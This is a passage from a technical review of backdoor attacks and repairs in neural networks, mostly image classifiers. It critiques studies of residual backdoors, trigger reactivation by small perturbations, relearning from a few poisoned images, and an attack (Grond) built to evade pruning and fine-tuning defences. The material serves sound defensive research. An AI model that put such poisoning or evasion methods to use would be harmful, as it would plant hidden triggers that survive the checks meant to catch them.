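BEC = (1/N) Σ (S_R − S_C) / (S_B − S_C)

The sum runs over the N layers. For each layer, S_R is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and S_C is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. S_B is the backdoored model's similarity to itself, so it equals 1.

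Suppose that in one layer the clean model has a similarity of 0.40 to the backdoored model and the repaired model has 0.85. The layer contributes (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75, so by this measure the repaired model is three-quarters of the way from clean to backdoored. In a layer where the clean model has 0.90 and the repaired model 0.95, the score is 0.5, although the two differ by only 0.05. Zhu, Liang and Wu give the coefficient's range as 0 to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If the repaired model's similarity in the first layer were 0.30, below the clean model's, the layer would score −0.17.

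The coefficient stayed high in many repaired models whose ASR was close to zero. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, but notably high after FST, even though FST had produced the lowest ASR for four of the seven triggers. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that the first three repairs work somewhat like adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify deliberately altered images correctly, while FST mainly interrupts the backdoor by resetting the last layer. If so, the earlier layers of an FST model process triggered images much as they did before the repair, but the new last layer no longer assigns those images to the target class.

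### What else could raise the coefficient

Unlike the clean model, a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so it will resemble the backdoored model in many ways that have nothing to do with the trigger. The choice of neurons adds to this resemblance, because a neuron that detects the trigger in the backdoored model usually still has a related function after a light repair. The neuron in the same position of a separately trained clean model may do something entirely different. A clean model fine-tuned on a few thousand images would probably also resemble its earlier version much more than it resembled an unrelated model. An exactly repaired model would be a useful check, because if its coefficient were also high, the measure would mostly be detecting common origin.

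Centring is also a problem because all the images in the comparison carry the trigger, so subtracting the average removes any response that the trigger produces equally in all of them. For example, a neuron might have activations of 11, 12 and 13 on three triggered images in the backdoored model, and 1, 2 and 3 in the repaired one. After centring, both models have −1, 0 and 1, so their similarity is 1, although the repair has removed most of the neuron's activation. Real trigger responses vary from image to image, so the coefficient captures some of the response, but it can stay high when the response has become much weaker.

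A high coefficient is therefore a reason to look for a residual backdoor, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Only the model's behaviour can show whether it still gives the attacker's answer.

### A small change to the trigger

For the behavioural test, an optimiser looks for one small change to the trigger that makes the repaired model assign as many triggered images as possible to the target class. Zhu, Liang and Wu allowed each colour value to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 steps. They ran the search in two settings, one with access to the model's weights and one in which the searcher could only submit images and see the scores. These are the average ASRs on CIFAR-10 over the seven triggers:

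| Repair | Altered trigger, with access | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| Mean | 93.92% | 59.93% |

The original trigger had a mean attack success rate of 16.98% on the same models. The altered triggers raised that mean by 76.94 percentage points with access and by 42.95 points with queries only.

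These averages include failed repairs. Neural Cleanse had left four of the seven backdoors working, and NAD had left three partly working. The ASR has little room to rise when a repair fails, and searching with queries only sometimes lowered it. For example, after NAD, the original LF trigger succeeded 75.47% of the time, while the altered one succeeded 17.01% of the time. The repair had brought the ASR below 10% in 32 of the 42 cases. In those cases, altering the trigger raised the average ASR from 2.3% to 92.1% with access to the model and to 55.5% with queries only.

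The search with access clearly failed only for Input-Aware after i-BAU, where the altered trigger reached an attack success rate of 21.78%. i-BAU trains the model against a single change that works on every image, and the search looks for a similar change. But i-BAU did not protect against altered triggers for Blended or LF, which reached 99.63% and 99.04%.

In another test, Zhu, Liang and Wu applied changes they had computed on other repaired models, using a different size limit for the changes. They report average ASRs from 70.33% for FST to 99.51% for NAD. However, the seven figures for FT-SAM in this test match, to two decimal places, the seven for i-BAU in the test with access. One set is almost certainly a copying error, and the figures probably belong to i-BAU, because the low value for Input-Aware, 21.78%, is close to the 19.56% that i-BAU had with queries only.

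### The same search on clean models

Adversarial perturbations can also make a clean model predict a chosen class. If the search for an altered trigger finds such a perturbation, the altered trigger will succeed whether or not any of the backdoor remains, and the original trigger may contribute nothing to that success.

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested this by running the search on clean models:

| Model and dataset | Clean, with access | Repaired, with access | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
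|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Mean | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the network used to measure the 76.94-point rise, the search succeeded on 85.00% of images in a model with no backdoor. A clean model would assign about 1% of triggered images to the target class before the search, so its rise is around 84 points, more than the average rise in the repaired models. Only a difference between repaired and clean models, not the size of the rise itself, can therefore be evidence for a dormant backdoor.

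With access, this difference is 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, 13.8 on the traffic signs, 16.4 with VGG19 and 31.3 on Tiny ImageNet. The mean is 17.6 points, or 22% of the successes on repaired models. The search achieves the other 78% without a backdoor. With queries only, the mean difference is 12.0 points, again a little over a fifth of the successes.

Failed repairs account for some of the difference between repaired and clean models. Leaving out the four models that Neural Cleanse apparently returned unchanged lowers the query-only average for CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 from 59.93% to 56.4%, just below the clean model's 56.98%. The query-only test therefore gives no evidence in this setting that repaired models are easier to attack than a clean one. With access to the model, the average falls only to 93.3%, and a difference of about 8 points remains. The averages for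 the other datasets also include all the repairs, so triggers that never stopped working may account for part of the larger differences there.

The repair could also make a model more fragile. Fine-tuning on a small set of images can lower accuracy and move ordinary pictures closer to the boundary between two classes. A clean model put through the same repair would therefore be a better control than an untouched one, and each repair would need its own control. Zhu, Liang and Wu give only one clean-model figure for each combination of network and dataset.

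Subtracting the clean model's success rate may also underestimate the role of the backdoor. On some images, the altered trigger may succeed in the repaired model because of what is left of the backdoor, and in the clean model because of an ordinary weakness. Subtraction removes these images from the count. When the trigger already succeeds on 85% of images in the clean model, a backdoor can add at most 15 points, and the repaired models' rate was 8.9 points higher. The difference measures how much more vulnerable a repaired model is than a clean one, not how many successes depend on the old backdoor.

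Tiny ImageNet is the most informative case because its clean model resists the search best. With 200 classes, it is harder for a single small change to move pictures of every kind into one class. The search succeeded on 71.04% of images for the repaired models and 39.76% for the clean one. When it could only query the models, the success rate for the repaired models was nearly three times that for the clean one. Unless failed repairs explain most of this gap, some of the repaired models probably kept a weakness that the clean model never had.

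A lower limit on the change would make the same comparison possible on CIFAR-10. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the search rarely reached high ASRs on repaired models when the limit was small, and came close to 100% against every repair when it was large. They compared repaired models with clean ones only at a limit of 0.05. At some lower limit, the search may rarely succeed on clean models but often succeed on repaired ones, which would be much stronger evidence.

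### Whether the coefficient predicts the result

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested whether the altered triggers were only adversarial perturbations, in which case their success shouldn't depend on how closely the repaired model resembles the backdoored one. For each attack, in the setting with access, they correlated the repaired models' coefficients with the altered trigger's ASR. The correlation was strong in most cases. This supports their account in a way that the average ASRs can't, because it links the trigger's success to a measurement made inside the model.

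But each correlation rests on only six repairs, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For four of the triggers, one of the six is a model that Neural Cleanse apparently left unchanged. An unchanged model has a coefficient of exactly 1 and an ASR near 100% by any method, which raises the correlation without providing evidence about backdoors that a repair has made dormant. For Blended, all six ASRs lie between 98.37% and 99.93%, so even a perfect correlation would concern differences of little practical importance.

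The repairs also differ in ways that could affect both the coefficient and the ASR. SAU and i-BAU train the model to withstand small changes to its images, which makes any model's predictions harder to change. This training also changes how the neurons respond, which lowers the similarity to the backdoored model. The coefficient and the ASR could therefore fall together even if the altered triggers didn't use the backdoor.

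Zhu, Liang and Wu answer the adversarial-example objection more directly in their conference slides. They compare the original trigger, the altered trigger and a general perturbation that starts from ordinary images instead of triggered ones. They report that the two triggers activate the model in very similar ways, while the general perturbation works quite differently. They also found a successful change more quickly when they started from the original trigger, and both triggers withstood random noise better than the general perturbation did.

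The similar activations are expected because an image with the altered trigger differs from the one with the original trigger by at most 13 steps per colour value. The faster search is better evidence that the backdoor remains, but a patch or an overlay also hides part of the picture, which could make any model easier to mislead. Starting the search from a trigger the model never saw in training would show how much of the speedup comes from the backdoor.

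A defender can add random noise to each incoming image to disturb an altered trigger. For Blended with queries only, noise of up to 0.01 lowered clean accuracy by less than a point after FT-SAM and left the ASR at 90.89%, slightly higher than without noise. Noise of up to 0.05, the same limit as for the change itself, lowered clean accuracy by 21 to 25 points across four repairs, and the ASR was still between 57% and 75%. Zhu, Liang and Wu list noise as a limitation of their attack, but few defenders would use noise that lowers clean accuracy by 21 points or more.

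They also expect altered triggers to be harder to find if a repair lowers both the ASR and the coefficient. A defender can't target the coefficient directly, because she would need the trigger and a clean model to calculate it. She can still try to move the model away from its starting point. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes a repair called D3 that does this by pushing the weights away from their backdoored values.

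### Other tests of repaired models

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) faced the same objection to their own test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The test alters each image separately, changing each colour value by up to 16 steps. The first version also fooled clean models, so they suspected that it was producing adversarial examples. They added a penalty for changes that also fool an exactly repaired model, which they used as a stand-in for a clean one. They then compared the results on repaired and clean models. Min and Qin had helped to develop FST, one of the repairs tested.

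This builds the control into the search, so a success on a repaired model is better evidence about the backdoor. The stand-in isn't neutral, though, because an exactly repaired model has been trained to classify triggered images correctly, while a clean model has never seen the trigger. Some changes could avoid the penalty because of that training, so the comparison with real clean models is still necessary.

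*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) provides an outside test of altered triggers. Its repair method, IMS, learns which channels of the network to delete so that the remaining model classifies clean images correctly, while deleting the other channels instead would keep the backdoor and lose the ordinary task. The paper applies the re-activation test to models repaired with IMS, FT-SAM and SAU on the GTSRB traffic signs. IMS kept the ASR below 50% in half of the cases. SAU resisted best, as in the query-only results on CIFAR-10, but the altered triggers still caused other errors in the model it repaired.

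An ASR of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a repair failed. Zhu, Liang and Wu reached 53.33% on a clean traffic-sign model with access to it and 50.87% with queries. If the two set-ups are comparable, IMS models with an ASR below 50% are no easier to push towards the target than a model without a backdoor. The ASR doesn't measure the errors after SAU, which are a separate problem.

Failures after repair are easier to attribute to the backdoor when the original trigger still causes them. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies world models, which predict how a situation will develop so that a controller can choose its actions. After every repair tested, the controller still chose an action closely aligned with the attacker's in more than a quarter of its decisions under the trigger. Matched clean models kept most of their performance under the same trigger. Nobody had optimised the trigger against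 the repaired models, so adversarial perturbations are unlikely to explain the difference.

A more direct way to look for a residual backdoor is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, did this with backdoored models before any repair. Vision transformers divide an image into squares and exchange information between them. For each model, Karayalçin and colleagues took the average difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images:

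r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

Across 33 models whose triggers had worked at least 90% of the time, adding r to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of the images to the target class on average. Removing the direction r from the weights lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the Blended attack on CIFAR-100 survived. Recovered accuracy was 64.7%, partly because the triggers also distort the images.

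Unlike the backdoor existence coefficient, r keeps the part of the response that all triggered images have in common. A researcher could take r from a backdoored model and add it to the activations of the same model after repair, then repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. If adding r made the model assign clean images to the target class and adding the random vectors didn't, the repaired model would still have the later part of the backdoor, which turns the internal signal into the target class. If adding r didn't have this effect, the result would be less conclusive, because the repair might have moved the signal to a different direction.

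## Retraining a repaired model on a few triggered images

If a repaired model learns its original trigger much faster than a clean model does, some of the backdoor probably remains. Min and colleagues test for this by retraining the repaired model on ordinary images mixed with a few triggered ones that carry the attacker's label, then measuring the ASR of the original trigger. Unlike the search for an altered trigger, which changes only the image, this test changes the model and keeps the original trigger.

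### One to ten triggered images

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues retrain for five epochs on 1,000 images. Depending on the attack, these include 5 images with the BadNets patch, 1 with the Blended overlay, 10 with the SSBA noise or 2 with the trigger from Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. The numbers are low because a clean model can also learn a trigger from enough examples. They report that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise a clean model's ASR.

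These are the ASRs for a ResNet-18 with a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Mean before retraining | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Clean-label after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.72% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% | 2.73% |
| Exact repair | 1.34% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% | 2.22% |
| ANP | 1.48% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% | 83.90% |
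| i-BAU | 2.88% | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% | 98.32% |
| FT-SAM | 3.02% | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% | 87.26% |
| FST | 0.66% | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% | 93.94% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.55% | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% | 92.09% |

BTI-DBF uses a generator network to reconstruct a trigger, then retrains the model on correctly labeled images that carry it. All five ordinary repairs, including BTI-DBF, reduced the mean ASR to about 3% or less, but retraining on a few triggered images raised it again to between 84% and 98%. FST had the lowest mean ASR before this retraining and the second highest afterwards. The ASR of its Blended model rose from 0.81% to 99.87% after five training passes over a single triggered image.

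Min and colleagues report average gains of about 82 points for ANP and 85 for FST. FST's gain in the table is 93 points, so their averages apparently include other networks and poisoning rates.

The clean model is the essential control, and its mean rose by only two points. Its 8.12% for Blended shows that it had begun to learn the trigger from even one image, perhaps because Min and colleagues test this overlay at twice the strength they use in training. With many more triggered images, the clean model would have matched the repaired models, and the test would not have distinguished them.

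They write that models repaired with any of the methods they tested quickly regain the backdoor, which is true of the averages but not of every model. In the larger ResNet-50 repaired with i-BAU, retraining brought the attack success rate of the BadNets patch back to only 17.94%. In a ResNet-18 repaired with ANP, the Blended backdoor with a 1% poisoning rate reached only 0.82% after retraining, compared with 2.77% in the clean model.

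### What exact repair adds to the comparison

In exact repair, Min and colleagues add the true trigger to 10% of the defender's clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model for 20 epochs. This shows what a repair could achieve with full knowledge of the trigger. Retraining the repaired model on a few triggered images raised the mean ASR only from 1.34% to 2.22%.

This is slightly below the clean model's 2.73%, and the gap is widest for Blended, at 4.93% against 8.12%. This is probably because exact repair teaches the model that a frog with the trigger is still a frog. The few triggered images in the retraining set have to overcome that rule, while a clean model has no rule about the trigger. Exact repair is therefore a demanding standard for resistance to relearning, but it doesn't make the model equivalent to one never trained on the trigger. It also has to run for long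 enough. Riaz and Yu made their rarely firing backdoors by training on the same kind of data and stopping early.

### Mixing the backdoored and repaired weights

To find out why exact repair resists retraining, Min and colleagues looked at the models that lie between the backdoored one and the repaired one. Both have the same design, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and a researcher can mix them:

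W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixture (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁ combines the backdoored weights W₀ with the repaired weights W₁. It is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. At t = 0.25, a weight that is 0.8 in the backdoored model and 0.4 in the repaired one becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the error stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. If it doesn't, researchers say the models lie in different basins, which are separate regions of weights with low loss. Min and colleagues plot the backdoor's error, 1 − ASR, so a low value means the trigger works.

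After exact repair, the ASR stays at or under 2% until the mixture is more than 80% backdoored model. With the other repairs, it exceeds 20% while the mixture is still less than half backdoored model. Mixing an exactly repaired model with one of the others gives a low ASR at every ratio, so these models appear to share a basin. Clean accuracy hardly changes between the backdoored and repaired models, so a defender with only clean images cannot tell where her model lies between the two.

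Min and colleagues infer that ordinary repairs move the weights just far enough for the trigger to fail, so retraining on a few triggered images can move them back. Exact repair moves the weights further from the backdoored model, so the same retraining isn't enough to restore the backdoor.

The plot only partly supports this explanation, because t is a fraction of the line between the backdoored and repaired models, not a distance. If the trigger stops working once the weights are 2 units from the backdoored model, a repaired model 4 units away would cross that limit at t = 0.5 and one 10 units away at t = 0.2, as the explanation requires. But exact repair could produce the same curve without moving the weights any further, by moving them in a direction that disables the trigger sooner. Retraining also doesn't have to follow the straight line back. A repair that deliberately increases the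 separation along this line is a better test of the explanation than the plot.

### Path-aware minimisation

Path-aware minimisation (PAM) is such a repair. It uses clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. At each training step, it computes the gradient at a point closer to the backdoored model and applies it to the current weights:

d = W₀ − Wᵢ

W̃ = Wᵢ + ρ d / ‖d‖

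Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − η∇L(W̃)

Here Wᵢ are the current weights, d is the direction back to the backdoored model and ρ is how far to go in that direction. L is the loss and η the learning rate. If the current model is 2 units from the backdoored one and ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient a quarter of the way back. The printed algorithm starts at the backdoored weights, W₀, where d is zero, so the first step presumably has to be an ordinary gradient step.

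PAM addresses the small gradients that also weaken fine-tuning on clean images. It computes its gradient at weights closer to W₀, where the model still misclassifies images with the reconstructed trigger that the current model classifies correctly, so the gradient keeps moving the weights away from W₀. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them in whatever direction raises the loss, without using the backdoored model's weights.

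In the table's set-up, PAM left a mean ASR of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On CIFAR-100, the mean ASR after retraining was 0.95%. ASRs were higher on Tiny ImageNet, at 7.81% for BadNets and 14.26% for SSBA, compared with 0.76% and 2.72% for a clean model. Min and colleagues report a mean of 7.48% for Tiny ImageNet, which doesn't fit their claim that the average stays below 4.5% on all three datasets.

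The size of the step back has a clear effect. These are the results for Blended on CIFAR-10:

| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

With ρ at 0.3 or 0.5, the ASR after repair is almost the same, but after retraining it is nearly four times as high at 0.3 as at 0.5. A defender who measured only the ordinary ASR would have little reason to prefer the larger step. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 triggers and 0.9 for the other two. A defender doesn't know which trigger she faces, but she can follow their suggestion to choose ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a limit such as 92%.

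They also combined BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers with the shift used in FT-SAM. Retraining brought those models' ASR back to 92–100%. PAM uses the same reconstructed triggers, so its advantage must come from the direction of the shift. This is the best evidence that a repaired model's position relative to the backdoored model affects relearning.

### A curved path through rearranged neurons

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the models between two sets of weights, but as the repair itself. Its method, two-stage symmetry connectivity (TSC), relies on the neurons in a layer having no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights rearranges the list of weights but doesn't change the network's outputs.

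Suppose one neuron responds to wheels and its neighbour to the trigger, and a copy of the network has the two swapped. If the two networks' weights are averaged, each neuron responds a little to both, and neither the ordinary rule nor the backdoor works properly. Training on clean images can then restore the ordinary rule without restoring the backdoor.

TSC starts by rearranging a copy of the backdoored model so that neurons in matching positions behave as differently as possible on clean images. It then trains a curve between the original θ_A and the copy θ_B:

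γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_AB + t²θ_B

Training on clean images adjusts only the curve's middle point, θ_AB. At t = 0.4, the setting for labelled images, the model consists of 36% of the original, 48% of the trained middle point and 16% of the copy. This model has poor accuracy on clean images, so TSC rearranges it to match the original as closely as possible, trains a second curve between the two and again takes the model at t = 0.4. The defender runs both stages three times, with a little fine-tuning in between.

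An older method, mode connectivity repair, skips the rearrangement and trains a curve from the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned copy, so both ends have the backdoor in the same neurons. In a CIFAR-10 test with 5% poisoning, the ASR of Blended stayed at 99.01% after this repair. TSC lowered it from 99.61% to 10.53% and reduced clean accuracy by 3.5 points. After TSC, the ASR was 1.90% for BadNets and 2.18% for SSBA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 0.5% poisoning, TSC lowered the ASR of Blended from 94.32% to 12.63% and accuracy from 84.44% to 76.58%.

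Peng and colleagues count any ASR below 15% as a successful defence, which is generous when a clean ten-class model would score about 1%. Their theorem proves that TSC raises an upper limit on the loss on triggered images, but not that it raises the loss itself, as they describe it, so the loss could still be low. The support for TSC therefore comes from the experiments, whose main results are ASRs measured straight after the repair. Retraining would be a natural next test, because the model produced by each round of TSC is still partly a copy of the previous one.

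### PAM and a later repair in other hands

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues, who did not develop FT-SAM, repeated the retraining test with ten attacks. They compared existing repairs with their own, BI-BAU. They start from the observation that a network often loses an old task when it learns a new one, and loses more of it when the two are similar. The best way to make a model forget a backdoor would be to train it on something that closely resembles the backdoor but has the correct labels.

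They define complete removal by comparison with a clean model:

f_repaired(x) = f_clean(x), for ordinary and triggered images x

This is a stricter standard than an ASR of zero, because the repaired model must also give the clean model's answers on triggered images. To approach this standard, BI-BAU needs altered images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but a clean model would classify correctly. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the partly repaired one instead. It alternates between altering the images and training the model on them with their true labels, so this substitute for the clean model should improve as the repair proceeds. Only one of BI-BAU's two versions requires the defender to know the target class.

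These are the mean ASRs for a ResNet-18, before and after retraining:

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repair | 0.44%, 10.04% | 0.00%, 4.24% |
| ANP | 17.07%, 51.35% | 34.73%, 82.03% |
| SAU | 10.83%, 77.73% | 20.91%, 85.51% |
| PAM | 12.86%, 45.18% | 14.82%, 64.61% |
| BI-BAU, target known | 3.97%, 16.74% | 5.29%, 13.53% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 3.91%, 12.48% | 4.44%, 31.91% |

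PAM does much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Part of the reason is the choice of attacks, several of which make the model represent triggered and ordinary images similarly. But attack success also reached 58.10% for PAM's BadNets model, compared with 1.47% in the tests of Min and colleagues at the same poisoning rate and with the same number of triggered images. The retraining sets may differ in how many ordinary images they include. Zhu and colleagues report adding 0.02% of the training data, or 10 images on CIFAR-10, while Min and colleagues added 2%. If the 0.02% figure isn't a misprint, a third of the retraining images in the BadNets test carried the trigger, which made the test far more severe.

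On eight of the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, BI-BAU leaves an average attack success rate of 13.3%, compared with 0.44% for exact repair. The averages over all ten attacks are closer, at 12.48% and 10.04%, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that BI-BAU nearly matches exact repair. However, almost all of exact repair's 10.04% comes from the other two attacks, SSBA, at 26.10%, and Refool, which uses a reflection as its trigger, at 70.80%.

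The 70.80% is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison. Exact repair may have failed against Refool, or the reflection may be so easy to learn that any model would learn it from two images. Zhu and colleagues write that clean models resist retraining well, but their main comparison doesn't include a clean model.

The experiments also used different BI-BAU settings for different attacks, with one for most triggers, a second for Refool and a third for four other difficult ones. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which setting to use. The repair also lowers accuracy. With the version that doesn't need the target class, accuracy fell from 90.32% to 84.18% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.82% to 36.29% on Tiny ImageNet.

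*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) varies the number of poisoned examples used to retrain a model that describes images in words, from 10 to 500, which is more informative than testing a single number. After two pruning repairs, 50 examples were enough for a high ASR, while after the paper's own repair, OrthoPurify, the ASR rose much more slowly. The paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but showing this would require a clean model's curve, and the paper compares only repaired and unrepaired models.

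### What fast relearning shows

If a repaired model relearns the backdoor faster than a clean model learns it, the repair may have suppressed the link between the trigger and the target class without removing it, so retraining only has to undo the suppression. Alternatively, the repair may have destroyed the link but left features that respond to the trigger. Retraining would then only have to build a new link, while a clean model has to learn both the features and the link.

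FST seems to fit the second explanation, because it works mainly by resetting the last layer. If the earlier layers still separate triggered images from ordinary ones, the new layer needs only a few examples to connect triggered images with the target class again. The features that separate them count as a residual backdoor under either explanation, but the model still contains the attacker's rule only under the first.

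*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) includes a useful control, although its backdoors don't use pixel triggers. It studies adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a large model to specialise it. After one epoch on five poisoned examples, the ASR of a repaired adapter jumped from 0% to 100%. The original model without an adapter and a model with a harmless adapter both stayed at 0%. The jump must therefore be due to the earlier backdoor rather than to fine-tuning in general. The experiment can't show whether the repair left the backdoor's rule intact or left only some of its features.

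In the tests of Min and colleagues, the triggered images carry the attacker's original label. Changing that label to a new class could separate the two explanations. If a repaired model learned to connect the old trigger with the new class just as quickly, its features would explain the speed. If it was quick only with the old class, some of the old link must have survived. A repair might also make a model quicker to learn any pattern, which a test with a new trigger of the same kind could check.

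The backdoor existence coefficient also seems unable to predict how easily a repaired model will relearn its backdoor. Zhu and colleagues measured it for seven of their attacks, using a version rescaled to stay between 0 and 1. On the original scale, a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Converted back to that scale, the scores of SAU's models are at most 0.12, yet retraining returned their ASRs to between 45% and 97%. ANP's BadNets model scores 0.62, but its ASR reached only 3.60% after retraining. The coefficients and ASRs may come from separate runs of each repair, but that probably doesn't explain differences this large.

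Slow relearning is also ambiguous. Exact repair, PAM and BI-BAU all train the model to give the correct label on images with the trigger or an imitation of it. A model could therefore pass the test because it has learned to ignore the trigger, even if some of the old features remain. Giving a clean model the same training before the test would show how much of the resistance comes from learning to ignore the trigger.

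An attacker who can't change the weights can't retrain the model, so the test is mainly a diagnostic. The other test by Min and colleagues changes the images and raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average, but it has the same limit because computing the changes requires the retrained model. An attacker who controls the weights has less need of the old backdoor, since he could plant a new one with more triggered images. The practical danger is greatest when the owner later adapts a repaired model to new pictures from outside. An attacker could supply some of those pictures without touching the weights, and after an ordinary repair he might need only a handful.

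## Backdoors that keep a high success rate after repair

Altered triggers and retraining show what may remain of a backdoor after a repair has lowered its ASR. With some backdoors, though, the original trigger still works most of the time after the usual repairs. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who invented a new attack and want to show that existing defences fail against it, but one of their papers starts with a finding that favours defenders.

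### Hidden triggers leave conspicuous neurons

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 12 attacks and 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Many of the attacks use triggers that people can't see, or make triggered images resemble ordinary ones in the model's internal features. Neither method conceals the traces that the backdoor leaves in the model's weights. Xu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output changes when they add the trigger to an image. In backdoored models, some neurons changed far more than any neuron in a clean model. They deleted the most sensitive neurons in models with ten of the attacks, and each time found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. A defender can't repeat this without the trigger, but the result shows that the backdoor occupies neurons that a defender could delete with little loss of accuracy.

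Nine of the 17 defences are repairs, and only these faced all 12 attacks. The models were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, usually with 5% of the images poisoned. Most repairs had 500 clean images. Two are new here. CLP deletes neurons whose weights can amplify a small change the most, and needs no images. RNP makes the model unlearn clean images and then recover, which exposes the neurons to delete. These figures summarise the results over the 12 attacks:

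| Repair | Family | Mean ASR | Attacks left below 10% | Attacks left above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Pruning | 56.3% | 4 | 7 |
| ANP | Pruning | 15.8% | 8 | 1 |
| CLP | Pruning | 22.7% | 9 | 2 |
| RNP | Pruning | 22.7% | 6 | 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 42.7% | 5 | 5 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | 5.4% | 10 | 0 |
| i-BAU | Fine-tuning | 28.4% | 5 | 2 |
| FST | Fine-tuning | 30.7% | 5 | 2 |
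| BTI-DBF | Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 6 | 4 |

Xu and colleagues count an attack as defeated if its ASR falls below 60%, which happened in 84 of the 108 tests. With a 10% limit, 58 would count. Average ASR was almost the same after fine-tuning (29.0%) and pruning (29.4%), although they consider fine-tuning the stronger family. The choice of method within a family matters much more. FT-SAM left no attack with an ASR above 24% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points.

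The invisible triggers were among the easiest to remove. WaNet's warp had an average ASR of 2.6% after pruning and 1.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 39.7% and 62.0% for the more visible Blended overlay. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that changes the pixels less must produce a stronger response inside the model, which makes the neurons that respond to it stand out. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, likewise report that i-BAU, FT-SAM and FST often bring the ASR of older attacks close to zero. Both teams were introducing a new attack, so they benefit if older ones look weak.

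The finding is less certain for larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, three of eight existing attacks still had ASRs of 76% or more after FT-SAM. One of them, AdvDoor, stayed above 60% after each of the three repairs tested. FT-SAM's usual settings reduced accuracy to 46.5%, so Xu and colleagues shortened the repair to 25 epochs, which may have weakened it.

### A backdoor without conspicuous neurons

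Xu and colleagues then built an attack, Grond, to avoid this weakness. The attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. The trigger is faint noise, which on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The poisoned images keep their correct labels. During training, the attacker stops individual neurons from becoming much more sensitive than the others in their layer. This spreads the backdoor over many neurons, each contributing only a little.

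On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, Grond's ASR was 98.04% before repair. With the nine repairs, it ranged from 80.07% (FT-SAM) to 99.92% (FST). It averaged 91.7% after pruning and 93.4% after fine-tuning, about three times the averages for the other attacks. FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, so it changed the model without removing the backdoor.

This fits how the repairs work. Pruning depends on finding a few suspicious neurons to delete, and FT-SAM mainly shrinks neurons with unusually large weights. When Xu and colleagues used the true trigger to find and delete the most sensitive neurons in a Grond model, clean accuracy fell as well. They also recorded how FT-SAM changed 512 neurons. It changed a few of them greatly in a BadNets model, but the changes in the Grond model were smaller and no small group stood out.

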